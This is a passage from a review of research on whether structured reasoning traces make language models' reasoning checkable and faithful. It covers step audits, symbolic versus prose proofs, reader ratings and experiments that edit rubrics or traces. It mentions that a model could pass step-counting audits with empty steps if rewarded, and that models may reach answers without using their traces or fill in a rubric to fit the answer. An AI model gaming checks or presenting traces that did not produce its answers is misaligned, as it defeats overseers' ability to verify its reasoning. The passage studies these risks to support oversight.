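The main purpose of the notation was to make traces checkable. Leng and colleagues convert each log into a table with a row for every step, then run short tests on it, which they call audits. An audit for skipped rules needs two counts. For the invented log above, it gives:

```
rules  = length of the list that analyze_input returned    3
checks = number of evaluate_rule steps                     2
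passes if checks = rules                                   fails
```

The test requires no medical knowledge and no second model. If the reasoning were written in prose, a person or another model would have to decide which sentences count as applying a rule.

The results for the trained model on MedCalcV2 were:

| Audit | Traces that fail | Correct answers if it fails | Correct answers if it passes |
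|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: one data-extraction step per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rules: points added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas: result formatted well | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas: arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

A failed audit is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong on the rule-based calculations, but most audits predict little about correctness on the formulas. Although half of the traces contain inexact arithmetic, MedCalcV2 accepts answers within a tolerance, so small errors rarely make an answer count as wrong.

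Even the useful audits miss most mistakes. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 380 rule problems, of which the model got about 216 wrong. The audit for skipped rules fails 53 traces, about 42 of which have wrong answers, so it catches roughly one in five wrong answers. More than half of the traces that pass still end in a wrong answer. An overseer could use the audit to pick traces for closer inspection, but not to certify that the rest are correct.

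This is because the audit counts steps without checking their content. If the model had read the temperature of 38.6 from the wrong patient's record, the log would look the same. Leng and colleagues compare audits to software tests, which can only find the faults someone thought to test for. They saw an extreme case in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they prompted to use the notation but didn't train. On the rule problems, its traces failed the structural audits at most 5% of the time, yet only 31% of its answers were correct.

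The audits also work on a stronger model that was prompted, not fine-tuned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, using the notation on the rule problems, answered correctly 18% of the time when it skipped an evaluation step and 43% when it didn't. A prompt with a couple of examples was enough, so developers who can't retrain a model can use the audits too.

Leng and colleagues suggest that audits could one day contribute to the training reward. That would probably make the audits weaker evidence, because a model can pass a check that counts steps by writing an empty evaluation step for every rule, and rewarding it for passing would encourage this.

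### Flagging unusual traces

Someone has to write those audits by hand for each task. Leng and colleagues also tried an automatic alternative, the *typicality audit*. It reduces each trace to its sequence of step names, such as "analyze_input, get_data, evaluate_rule, sum_rules", fits a statistical model to the sequences from many traces, and flags traces with improbable sequences as suspicious. The method never uses the correct answers.

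They sorted the traces by probability and compared the least typical third with the most typical. With one of the better statistical models, accuracy on the formulas was 72% in the least typical third and 97% in the most typical. With a simpler model, accuracy on the rules was 32% and 57%, respectively. For formulas, this is a substantial improvement over the hand-written audits, which had provided little information.

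What "typical" means here is less clear. The simplest statistical model uses only the frequency of each kind of step, not the order, yet it did almost as well as the more complex ones. The probability of a sequence also tends to fall with each added step, so the audit may largely be flagging long traces, which tend to come from problems with more parts. If so, it would be detecting hard problems more than faulty reasoning.

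On the rule problems, Claude Sonnet 3.5's most typical reasoning traces were about 14 points less accurate than its least typical ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then used typicality to decide which problems deserved further attempts. With a limit of five attempts per problem, this method used 55% as many samples as a majority vote over five attempts. Its accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 45.3% for the majority vote and 44.2% for a single attempt. The test had only 190 problems, so those gaps amount to three and five problems, and at other limits the majority vote sometimes did better. The audits could identify doubtful traces, but further attempts seldom fixed them.

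### The same proofs in words and in symbols

Leng and colleagues' two models learned from solutions by different writers. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, kept the solutions the same and changed only how they were written. They took about 12,700 logic problems with known proofs from two generated datasets, FLD and ProntoQA, and wrote the proofs in four styles:

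- *Prose* states each step in English.
- *Structured symbols* define a letter for every object and property, translate the facts into formulas, and then give the proof.
- *Filtered symbols* do the same, but leave out facts that the proof doesn't need.
- *Direct symbols* give formulas at once, without saying what the letters stand for.

The facts in FLD combine words at random, so background knowledge is no help. One step of a proof looks roughly like this in prose and in symbols:

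```
fact3 & assump1 -> int1: This wormhole shines chemoimmunology and is catadromous
From fact3 and assump1, we derive int1: A(a) ∧ B(a)
```

The "prose" has a fixed structure. It numbers its steps and names the premises of each one, much like the numbered rules and running list of facts that Nguyen, Dang and Inoue used in their prompts. The experiment therefore compares English against formulas within that structure, and doesn't test what happens without it.

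The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on each style. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent. The training problems needed at most 15 steps, so the last column shows accuracy on longer proofs than the model had seen. The model was not trained on FOLIO or Multi-LogiEval.

| Training | FLD | ProntoQA | FOLIO | Multi-LogiEval | FLD, 16–19 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
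| None | 31.7 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 40.5 | 25.5 |
| Prose | 67.5 | 99.6 | 57.1 | 71.3 | 46.0 |
| Structured symbols | 63.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 58.5 |
| Filtered symbols | 66.7 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 50.8 | 62.5 |
| Direct symbols | 52.8 | 98.8 | 48.3 | 53.9 | 27.5 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that prose generalises best. Their evidence for this on unfamiliar problems comes mostly from Multi-LogiEval, where prose led the best symbolic style by 12 points with Llama and by 3 with Qwen. On FOLIO, prose led by one point with Llama, a difference of two questions out of 203.

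On longer proofs, Qwen did better with prose, while Llama did better with structured or filtered symbols. Qwen scored 52.5% on the longest problems with prose and between 34% and 45% with the symbolic styles. All of these long problems are either provable or disprovable, so a model that guessed between the two would be right half the time. The prose-trained Llama scored below that, presumably because it often answered "unknown".

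That habit seems to have helped it on another 100 FLD problems, which the facts don't settle and for which "unknown" is correct. On the problems that do have an answer, Llama got 71% right with structured symbols and 63% with prose, yet prose has the higher overall score. This suggests that prose led on FLD because Llama was better at recognising when a question had no answer. The published figures don't fit together exactly, though, since prose's overall score is slightly higher than its scores by length would allow even if Llama got every unsettled problem right.

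### Which proofs were sounder

Zhou and colleagues evaluate traces with the FineLogic framework. A step is *valid* if its conclusion follows from the premises it cites, *relevant* if a later step uses its conclusion, and *atomic* if it applies a single rule of inference. GPT-4.1-mini judged validity and atomicity, and its labels matched manual checks on over 98% of 200 steps. For each standard, the table gives the percentage of solutions in which every step meets it.

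| Model and training | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prose | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama, structured symbols | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama, filtered symbols | 21.8 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Llama, direct symbols | 33.7 | 10.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen, prose | 27.6 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen, structured symbols | 35.3 | 9.1 | 19.8 |
| Qwen, filtered symbols | 16.7 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
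| Qwen, direct symbols | 19.7 | 0.3 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted with examples | 13.1 | 33.8 | 5.7 |

The clearest advantage of symbols is in atomic steps, where structured symbols scored about twice as high as prose with both models. Since the training proofs had the same steps in every style, something about English seems to lead models to merge steps that formulas keep apart. A sentence can easily combine two inferences that separately labeled formulas would make visible. On validity, prose did best with Llama and structured symbols did best with Qwen, so these results don't show that symbolic reasoning is sounder in general.

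These are demanding standards. Even a judge that is right about 98% of steps would make at least one mistake in about 18% of ten-step proofs, if its mistakes were independent. Still, the scores show that a model can often reach the correct answer without a valid proof. With examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 answered 77% of FLD problems correctly, but only 13% of its solutions had no invalid step.

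The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the models' internal activity. They trained one probe to identify which facts a proof needed. For Llama, this probe scored 9.9% without fine-tuning and the same after fine-tuning on prose, 11.1% with structured or filtered symbols, and 18.5% with direct symbols. These scores fit whole numbers of problems out of 81, so the largest gain is from 8 problems to 15. They trained another probe to identify which steps the model could validly take next. For Llama, this probe's score rose from 32.0% to 51.5% with prose but only to 36.1% with structured symbols, while Qwen's scores barely changed with any style.

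The style with the most orderly written steps did not leave the clearest signs of those steps inside the model. Fine-tuning also hardly changed how early another probe could detect the final answer in the model's activity. Zhou and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly changes how models write out a solution and doesn't teach them to reach the answer sooner.

### What people thought of four kinds of trace

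Neither study asked anyone to read the traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, did. They used questions that give a list of dated facts about a person and ask what else was true at a certain time. For example, which position did the French politician Gilbert Collard hold while he was a member of the European Parliament? They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of four kinds of trace:

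- the original reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, in the cases where it had answered correctly;
- summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini;
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from R1's reasoning and answer;
- short traces that a program assembled from the known solution, which are correct by construction.

R1's reasoning about Collard runs to about 300 words. The short trace, leaving out the fixed wording around it, contains only this:

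```
relation   during
fact       Collard was general secretary from 30 November 2018 to 2022
```

The researchers recruited 100 people online, in four groups of 25, and each group saw only one kind of trace. (The paper's introduction mentions 125 people in five groups, but the abstract and method describe 100.) Each person read the same five questions with the model's answers and traces. They rated statements about the reasoning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and rated how much work the task took using questions from NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

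| Rating | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Short correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model answered as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| I had to work hard | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |

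Accuracy showed the opposite pattern. R1's reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, all except Qwen3-8B. The short correct traces and the deliberately wrong traces, which the researchers included for comparison, produced the least accurate models. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning traces to improve accuracy and should produce explanations for users separately.

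### Does length explain the reversal?

Length explains much of the difference in ratings. The summaries convey the same reasoning as the R1 traces in far fewer words. On ratings of whether the trace helped people understand the answer, they close about four fifths of the gap between the R1 traces and the short traces. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing repetition and detours. People rated the short traces only a little more helpful than the summaries and reported working harder on the short traces.

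Length may also explain the difference in accuracy, because a longer trace lets the model work through more of the problem in writing. R1 writes out a comparison of Collard's dates with those of every other position. The short trace goes straight to the right fact, so the model has to make all the comparisons before it writes anything. No condition had a trace that was both long and well organised, such as a table with one row per position and a column for whether the dates overlap. Without one, we can't tell whether readability itself reduces accuracy or whether the short traces just left out useful work.

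The results also depend on the task. In a longer version of the study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the researchers compared training on short correct traces with training on wrong traces and on answers alone. On the questions about dates, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
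| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |

The smaller models did better with wrong traces than with correct ones, which suggests they weren't using the traces' content to answer. For the largest model, correct traces made almost no difference compared with answers alone. But on questions that people had typed into a search engine, Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.4% with answers alone, 26.3% with correct traces and 20.3% with wrong ones. So correct traces can help, at least when a question requires finding the relevant passage in a long text.

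Another possibility is that models learn best from text that resembles what they would write themselves. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics solutions written by people or by a stronger model. Gemma-2-2B reached 17% accuracy with correct human solutions and 23% with the stronger model's. Even solutions with wrong final answers produced a higher score than the human ones. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions made them better training material, although the mathematics stayed the same. Correctness still mattered on a harder number puzzle, where the same model reached 36% with correct solutions and 16% with wrong ones.

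The familiarity of the training text could explain several of these results. R1's conversational style is probably closer to what language models already write than a fixed template is. English proofs are also closer than formulas, which would help explain why prose transferred better to Multi-LogiEval. Leng and colleagues' structured model may have gained on the medical tasks because it trained on traces written by Claude, while the prose model trained on the datasets' own solutions. However, a stronger model's style isn't always the most familiar. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned more from their own traces than from DeepSeek-R1's, and attributes this to differences in abstraction, notation and step size.

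If familiarity matters, a developer might do better to keep the model's own prose and add structure around it. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) describes a format in which a program splits a trace wherever the model writes something like "Wait" or "Hmm", and a larger model adds a one-line outcome after each piece. People could then read the outcomes and open the full text of any step that looked doubtful. But the outcomes are another model's summaries, so they could misdescribe the steps.

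### Three standards of readability

Leng and colleagues ask whether a program can check that the model followed a procedure. FineLogic evaluates whether each step is a proper inference. Bhambri and colleagues ask whether people feel that they understand the trace. A trace can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

Readers liked the short trace about Collard, but it isn't atomic, because the word "during" replaces every comparison of dates. It would still pass an audit that counted one relation and one fact. R1's reasoning would fail any such audit because it has no named steps, yet it contains information that an overseer might want and that the short trace omits. It includes Collard's party membership as another possible answer, and chooses between the two because the question asked for a single position. It also dismisses two entries in the list as probable errors because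 they didn't match R1's other information about him.

Bhambri and colleagues measured people's impressions of the traces, not their ability to find mistakes. The researchers could have tested how many of the deliberately wrong traces people caught, but they collected ratings only for the other four kinds. A short, confidently worded trace might get high ratings even when it is wrong. Their "faithfulness" questions are about whether the reasoning has gaps and agrees with the given facts, not whether it produced the answer.

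FineLogic's standard is the strictest about the steps, but it barely measures whether a person could follow them. Few people would want to read a proof about A(a) and B(a), even if every step were perfect. Leng and colleagues' logs name steps in ordinary words, which should help, but they repeat long inputs at each call. In one example, a school-level problem about seats in an auditorium takes eight calls.

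None of these standards tests whether the answer depends on the trace, and a developer who wants it to may have to train for that directly.

### From 7 billion parameters to larger models

These researchers trained only models with at most 9 billion parameters, and companies now deploy far more capable ones. Some of the findings should carry over better than others. If a 7-billion-parameter model can learn a notation from Claude's examples and keep its accuracy, a larger model probably can too, since stronger models tended to lose less accuracy in the format experiments. The skipped-rule audit gave similar results for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is some evidence that they aren't peculiar to small models.

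The comparisons between styles are much less reliable. On the longest FLD proofs, the best style differed between two models of nearly the same size. Short correct traces lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and by less than one point in the 8-billion-parameter model. This hints that the drop shrinks as models get larger, but the study includes only one larger model.

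Larger models also raise a problem that couldn't arise in these experiments. Because they depend less on written steps, they might learn the notation only as a style of presentation. Their traces could then pass audits and satisfy readers while having less effect on their answers.

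## Editing the written structure to see whether the answer follows

Audits, proof checks and reader ratings all examine the text of a trace. To find out whether the answer depends on that text, an experimenter has to change the written structure, keep the question the same and see whether the answer changes to match. Somov and colleagues built their March 2026 study around this test. Their motivating examples were a doctor who corrects an item on a model's diagnostic checklist and a teacher who changes a rubric, each expecting the model's conclusion to change accordingly.

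### A rubric with one item changed

Suppose a model grades a chemistry answer with a rubric of three items worth 2, 3 and 1 points. It marks each item true or false and then gives a score.

```
                                 model's rubric    edited rubric
names the right gas (2)          True              True
balances the equation (3)        True              False
gives the units (1)              False             False
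score that the rubric implies    5                 2
```

If the model's score was 5, it matched the model's own rubric. The experimenter then changes the middle item to false, leaves the student's answer unchanged, and asks for the score again. A model that scores from the rubric will now give 2. If the model still gives 5, it did not derive the score from the rubric and perhaps based it directly on the student's answer.

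The test only works if each structure implies exactly one answer, so Somov and colleagues chose tasks with a fixed rule C that turns a structure m into an answer C(m). Let y be the model's answer, m* the edited structure and y* the model's answer after the edit. Their measures are then:

```
agreement before editing      share of cases in which y = C(m)
agreement after editing       share of cases in which y* = C(m*)
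agreement before and after    share of cases in which both hold
gap                           agreement before editing
                              minus agreement before and after
```

The gap is the share of cases where the model's answer matched its own structure but not the edited one. Agreement before editing is by itself weak evidence that the answer depends on the structure, because a model could judge the student's answer twice, once for the rubric and once for the score, and the two judgments would usually agree.

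The gap can also mislead, because it can't be negative and ordinary mistakes enlarge it. Suppose a model always works from the rubric but adds up wrongly at random in 20% of cases. It would agree with the rubric 80% of the time before the edit and 80% of the time after it, but both times in only 64% of cases, which gives a gap of 16 points. It therefore helps to also compare agreement before the edit with agreement after it.

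### Four kinds of structure

| Dataset | Task | Written structure | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | Rubric of 6–8 true-or-false items | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim | Answers to 1–7 yes-or-no questions | 178 |
| TabFact | Decide whether a statement about a table is true | Query in a small formal language | 1,252 |
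| CRUXEval | Predict what a short Python function returns | Value of each variable after each line | 788 |

RiceChem's items carry weights, as in the invented rubric above, but the prompt told the models simply to count the items marked true. For TabFact, a model might translate "France won three medals" into this query:

```
eq{ count{ filter_eq{ all_rows; country; France } }; 3 } = True
```

The CRUXEval trace is the closest of the four to an explicit state because it records the value of every variable. In one example from the paper, a function sets y to x + 1 and returns y × 2. For an input of 3, the trace gives y = 4 and the answer is 8. The experimenters change the trace to y = 7, which implies an answer of 14.

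They tested twelve open models: six Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, three Llama 3 models, two Falcon 3 models and Gemma 2 2B. They turned off the separate reasoning text that Qwen 3 can write before it replies. After each edit, they started the model's reply with the edited structure, ending at a phrase such as "Final grade:", so the model only had to add the answer. In the standard prompt, they didn't tell the model that the structure might have been edited.

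### How often the answers followed

The table gives averages over the twelve models, in percent.

| Dataset | Agreement before editing | Agreement after editing | Before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63 | 58 | 46 | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 55 | 46 | 24 |
| TabFact | 29 | 48 | 22 | 7 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 30 | 23 | 24 |

The paper's text puts the three larger gaps at around 18 to 23 points, slightly below what its own results table gives.

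On RiceChem, agreement fell by only 5 points after the edit, so random slips could account for much of the gap. Qwen3-32B, for example, agreed with the rubric 85% of the time before the edit and 86% after, and its gap of 10 points is no larger than independent counting errors would produce. On AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, agreement fell by about 15 points, which a constant rate of slips can't explain. On TabFact, agreement rose, perhaps because many of the models' own queries were faulty and the experimenters replaced them with correct ones.

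The largest drop was on code, in the largest model.

| Model, on CRUXEval | Agreement before editing | Agreement after editing | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 35 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66 | 27 | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60 | 47 | 43 |

As the Qwen models got larger, their answers agreed more often with their own traces, but not with the edited ones. Qwen3-235B's agreement fell from 74% to 16% when its answers had to match both the original and the edited trace. It is good at working out what code returns, so it can get the answer from the function and the input without using the trace. Llama-3.1-70B followed the edits much more often, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

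It is debatable whether Qwen3-235B made a mistake. A trace with x = 3 and y = 7 contradicts a function that sets y to x + 1, and a careful programmer would treat the 7 as an error and return 8. Someone who deliberately changes an entry needs the model to follow the change, but a model that always followed its trace would carry every error through to the answer. The edit also creates a conflict between the trace and the question that may not arise in ordinary use. A model could use its trace when the two agree and rely on the question when they conflict, so failing to follow an edit doesn't prove that the original trace had no effect on the original answer.

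### False edits and true ones

Somov and colleagues introduced an error into the model's structure when it was correct and replaced the structure with the correct one when it was wrong. The models generally followed the errors more often than the corrections, most clearly on RiceChem and TabFact. This is discouraging for oversight, because a doctor or teacher would normally intervene to correct a mistake.

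However, the two kinds of edit were made on different problems. The true edits were made where the model had already made a mistake, and those problems are probably harder on average. A fairer comparison would use the same problems for both, for instance by introducing an error into a correct structure and later removing it.

In one of the paper's examples of a successful correction, the model's first grade didn't match its own rubric. The prompt told Qwen3-8B to count the true items, but it marked four of eight items true and gave a grade of 6. The paper describes 6 as the grade that the rubric supports. When the experimenters supplied the correct rubric, with two true items, the model gave the matching grade of 2.

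### Better answers from a structure the model doesn't follow

A structure can improve accuracy even if the answer doesn't reliably follow from it. On TabFact, the models averaged 41% accuracy when they answered directly and 49% when they wrote a query first. Yet their answers agreed with the query both before and after it was edited in only 22% of cases. Writing the query may have made the models attend more closely to the table.

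The gain is less certain than it looks from those averages. The 49% average with a query includes Qwen3-235B, which has no score for answering directly. Excluding that model lowers the average to 47%. Guessing would get about half of these true-or-false questions right, but Qwen3-1.7B got 11% without a query and Llama-3.2-3B got 0% with one. Scores that low probably mean the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers, so part of the change may come from the format of the replies.

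On AVeriTeC, the structure lowered accuracy. The eleven models with both scores averaged 82% when they answered directly and 61% when they filled in the checklist first. They evidently didn't need the checklist to judge most claims, so they could easily have answered without relying on it.

### Miscalculation or bypass

A model might fail to follow an edited structure because it can't work out what the structure implies, or because it takes its answer from the question. Somov and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by giving the models a tool that applies the rule C. The model still wrote the rubric, but then passed a list such as [True, False, True] to the tool, whose result counted as the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were small models on RiceChem, where the gap was still 26 points for Gemma-2-2B and 18 for Falcon-3-3B.

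From this, they conclude that the original gap is "largely computational". But when discussing code, they infer from the same experiment that capable models actively bypassed the trace. Both conclusions go further than the experiment supports. With the tool, a model's answer agrees with the structure if the model copies the structure into the call correctly, and even a model that would have ignored the rubric when choosing a score can do that. The tool makes the answer depend on the structure, but it doesn't show why the answer didn't depend on the structure before.

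Comparing agreement before and after the edit is more informative. The rule C is the same both times, so if the models merely had trouble applying it, agreement should be about equally low in both cases. This is roughly the pattern on RiceChem. On code, agreement drops sharply after the edit, so many of the original answers must have matched the trace for another reason, probably that the model had solved the problem from the function itself.

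AVeriTeC is harder to interpret. The instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist, but not how to combine the answers. If three questions bear on a claim and the experimenter changes one answer from yes to no, a model that reads the checklist carefully might still reasonably keep its verdict. The prompt's worked examples may convey the intended rule, but the model has to infer it from them.

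Accuracy with the tool also suggests that the models had been using more than their structures.

| Dataset | Model gives the answer | Tool computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 28% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 59% | 50% |
| TabFact | 49% | 28% |
| CRUXEval | 40% | 30% |

A tool that applied the rule perfectly did worse than the models on three of the four datasets. If the models had taken their answers only from their queries and traces, the tool should have done at least as well, so the models had apparently been getting some answers right despite faulty structures. But some of the loss may come from badly written tool calls, since the models had to write those too.

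A developer still has good reason to use a tool, because it guarantees that correcting the rubric corrects the score, provided the model passes the rubric to it accurately. However, mistakes in the rubric also carry over to the score, and the model can still reach its conclusion first and fill in the rubric to fit, much as some models write programs that contain only the answer.

### Telling the model to follow, and training it to

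The models may have treated the edited structures as mistakes because no instruction told them the edits were deliberate. To test this, Somov and colleagues added an instruction that someone might have altered the structure and that the model should trust it over the original question. A stronger version called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even when it contradicted common sense.

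On average, the instructions helped little. On AVeriTeC, agreement before and after the edit rose from 46% to 51% with the stronger version. But the results varied widely by model. Qwen3-32B rose from 50% to 76% and Llama-3.1-70B from 59% to 75%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 31% to 21%. Qwen3-235B fell from 10% to 1%, and its accuracy on the unedited problems fell from 40% to 0%. Even a model that reasons badly would get some two-way choices right, so Qwen3-235B had probably stopped writing its verdicts in a form the scoring program could read.

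For some of the larger models, then, much of the problem on AVeriTeC was that they reasonably resisted following a checklist that contradicted the evidence. The stronger instruction to follow the checklist also lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on unedited claims from 72% to 58%. On code, instructions made no difference to Qwen3-235B, which stayed at about 15%.

The researchers also trained two models to follow edits, using direct preference optimization. Each training example pairs a response that follows the edited structure with a "stubborn" one that keeps the original answer, and training makes the first more probable relative to the second. The table gives agreement before and after the edit, then accuracy, in percent.

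| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, agreement | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, agreement | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52 → 73 | 30 → 30 | 27 → 29 | 17 → 34 |
| AVeriTeC | 31 → 29 | 63 → 92 | 26 → 29 | 72 → 71 |
| TabFact | 19 → 26 | 46 → 79 | 17 → 18 | 46 → 76 |
| CRUXEval | 30 → 37 | 46 → 59 | 22 → 34 | 24 → 49 |

Only Qwen3-8B's result on RiceChem clearly supports the abstract's claim that this training "substantially improves" how well models follow edits. Llama's gain on code is no larger than the variation between three training runs. Accuracy often improved far more than agreement with the edits. On AVeriTeC, Qwen3-8B became much better at judging claims, and the share of its verdicts that matched its own checklists rose from 72% to 93%, yet it followed the edits no more often than before. Measuring only accuracy and self-consistency would not have revealed this.

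### Which steps of a long chain matter

A rubric is short and every item affects the score, but in a long chain of reasoning, some steps may matter much more than others. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a step matters in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by putting an error into it, cutting off all later steps and checking how much less strongly the model favoured the correct answer. For example, they changed "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs".

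Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The margin L is the highest score of a correct answer token minus the highest score of any other token. The researchers divide it by the typical spread of the model's scores, so that they can compare models. The effect of a damaged step is then:

```
drop = 100 × (L with the clean chain − L with the damaged chain) / |L with the clean chain|
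```

If the margin shrinks from 4 to 1, the drop is 75%. A negative drop means the error made the model favour the correct answer more strongly.

The experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks: school mathematics, the category puzzles in PrOntoQA, and working out which bracket must close next in a string of nested brackets. The table gives the average drop in percent and the step at which damage had the greatest effect.

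| Task and number of steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8 | 96.7, step 6 | 96.1, step 5 | 61.5, step 6 |
| PrOntoQA, 16 | 20.6, step 16 | 84.3, step 16 | −52.5, step 11 |
| Brackets, 12 | 3.0, step 11 | 9.5, step 11 | 12.5, step 9 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that steps stop mattering after a "reasoning horizon" about 70–85% of the way through the chain, and suggest that developers could cut off the rest. Their table gives a wider range, from 63% to 100%. On PrOntoQA, two of the three models were most sensitive to the last step, so the steps in their chains did not lose influence toward the end. Cutting off the later steps also makes the results ambiguous. If damaging step 10 has little effect, the model may not use step 10, or steps 1 to 9 may already contain enough to reach the answer.

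There is stronger evidence that models' dependence on their written steps varies by task and model. All three models relied heavily on their steps in mathematics. On PrOntoQA, Gemma answered 99% of the questions correctly but favoured the correct answer more strongly when the chain contained an error. This is plausible because small models in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiment did as well on PrOntoQA without written steps as with them.

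The chain in the bracket task records state explicitly as a running count, such as "Seen '{', stack depth is 2." Changing that count had little effect. The depth doesn't determine whether the next closing bracket should be round, square or curly, so a model could use its written record and still ignore the wrong number. A fair test has to change an entry that determines the answer, as the edits to rubrics and variables do.

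### Scoring only the correct answers

Ye and colleagues deliberately limited their test to problems with correct final answers, so that a general inability to solve the task wouldn't confuse the results. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, explain why this common precaution can bias a score. Let F be 1 if the model responds correctly to an edit and 0 otherwise, and let K be 1 if it answered the original problem correctly. The score for correct answers only, minus the score for all answers, is:

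```
E[FK] / E[K] − E[F] = (E[FK] − E[F] E[K]) / E[K] = Cov(F, K) / P(K = 1)
```

Here E is an average over the problems and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the model tends to respond correctly to edits on the same problems it originally solved. When the covariance is positive, leaving out wrong answers makes the model look more faithful than it is.

GLM-5.3 originally solved 51.5% of 1,000 arithmetic problems. It responded correctly to 50.7% of edits overall, to about 43% of those on problems it had got wrong, and to 58.1% of those on problems it had solved, which is 7.4 points above the overall rate. For three other models, this last difference was 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the first two could be due to chance. Part of the difference comes from difficulty, because problems with fewer operations are easier to solve both before and after an edit. The number of operations accounts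 for about 43% of GLM-5.3's difference.

The edits in this experiment changed a value in the problem, and the model then solved the edited version as a separate task. This shows how selection changes a score, but not how far a model relies on a trace it has already written. The bias could also go the other way, because a model that gets many correct answers from a shortcut may ignore edits to its trace in those same cases. In the rubric-and-code study, the most accurate model on code followed edits least often, although that compares different models rather than different problems within one model.

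Somov and colleagues avoid the problem in their overall figures by including cases with wrong answers. Their comparison of false edits with true ones still has the problem, because they sorted the cases by whether the model's structure was correct.

### The missing comparison with prose

These results don't show whether a model relies more on a notation than on prose, because neither study compared structured and prose traces on the same test. Somov and colleagues tested only structured traces, while Ye and colleagues used steps written in formulaic English. The studies also used different models, problems and measures, so comparing the 24-point gap on code with the 97% drop in mathematics doesn't support any conclusion about notation.

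In such a comparison, the same model would solve the same problem from the same recorded facts, written once as triples and once as plain sentences that state each fact only once. The experimenter would change the same fact in both versions, such as which box the key is in. The model might follow the edited triples more often than the edited sentences because the edit is unambiguous, or less often because it was trained on far more reasoning in sentences.

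In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define three properties that could apply to either kind of trace. Let P be the prompt, T the trace and A the answer.

- The trace is *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that the entropy H(A | T) is low.
- It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known, so that I(P; A | T) is close to zero.
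- It is *necessary* if changing the trace changes the answer.

The triple (key, in, blue box) is sufficient to answer where the key is. If the model would answer "blue box" whatever the triple contained, the triple isn't necessary. If a hint in the prompt affected the answer but wasn't reflected in the trace, the trace isn't complete. Editing a rubric mainly tests whether it is necessary.

These properties are hard to measure reliably. Jia and colleagues compared two models on cases where a hint had changed their answers. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. One measure of necessity, which compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the trace, ranked the two models in the opposite order. Another, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's internal representation, ranked them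 in the same order as the acknowledgment rates. Acknowledging a hint is an imperfect standard of faithfulness, so this comparison can't show which measure is right.

### Training the answer to go through the trace

A developer can also try to weaken the direct route from the question to the answer. Jia and colleagues did this during reinforcement learning and left the question visible when the model was in use. In one of their methods, the computation runs as usual, but only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the weight updates, so the learning signal goes into writing traces that support the answer.

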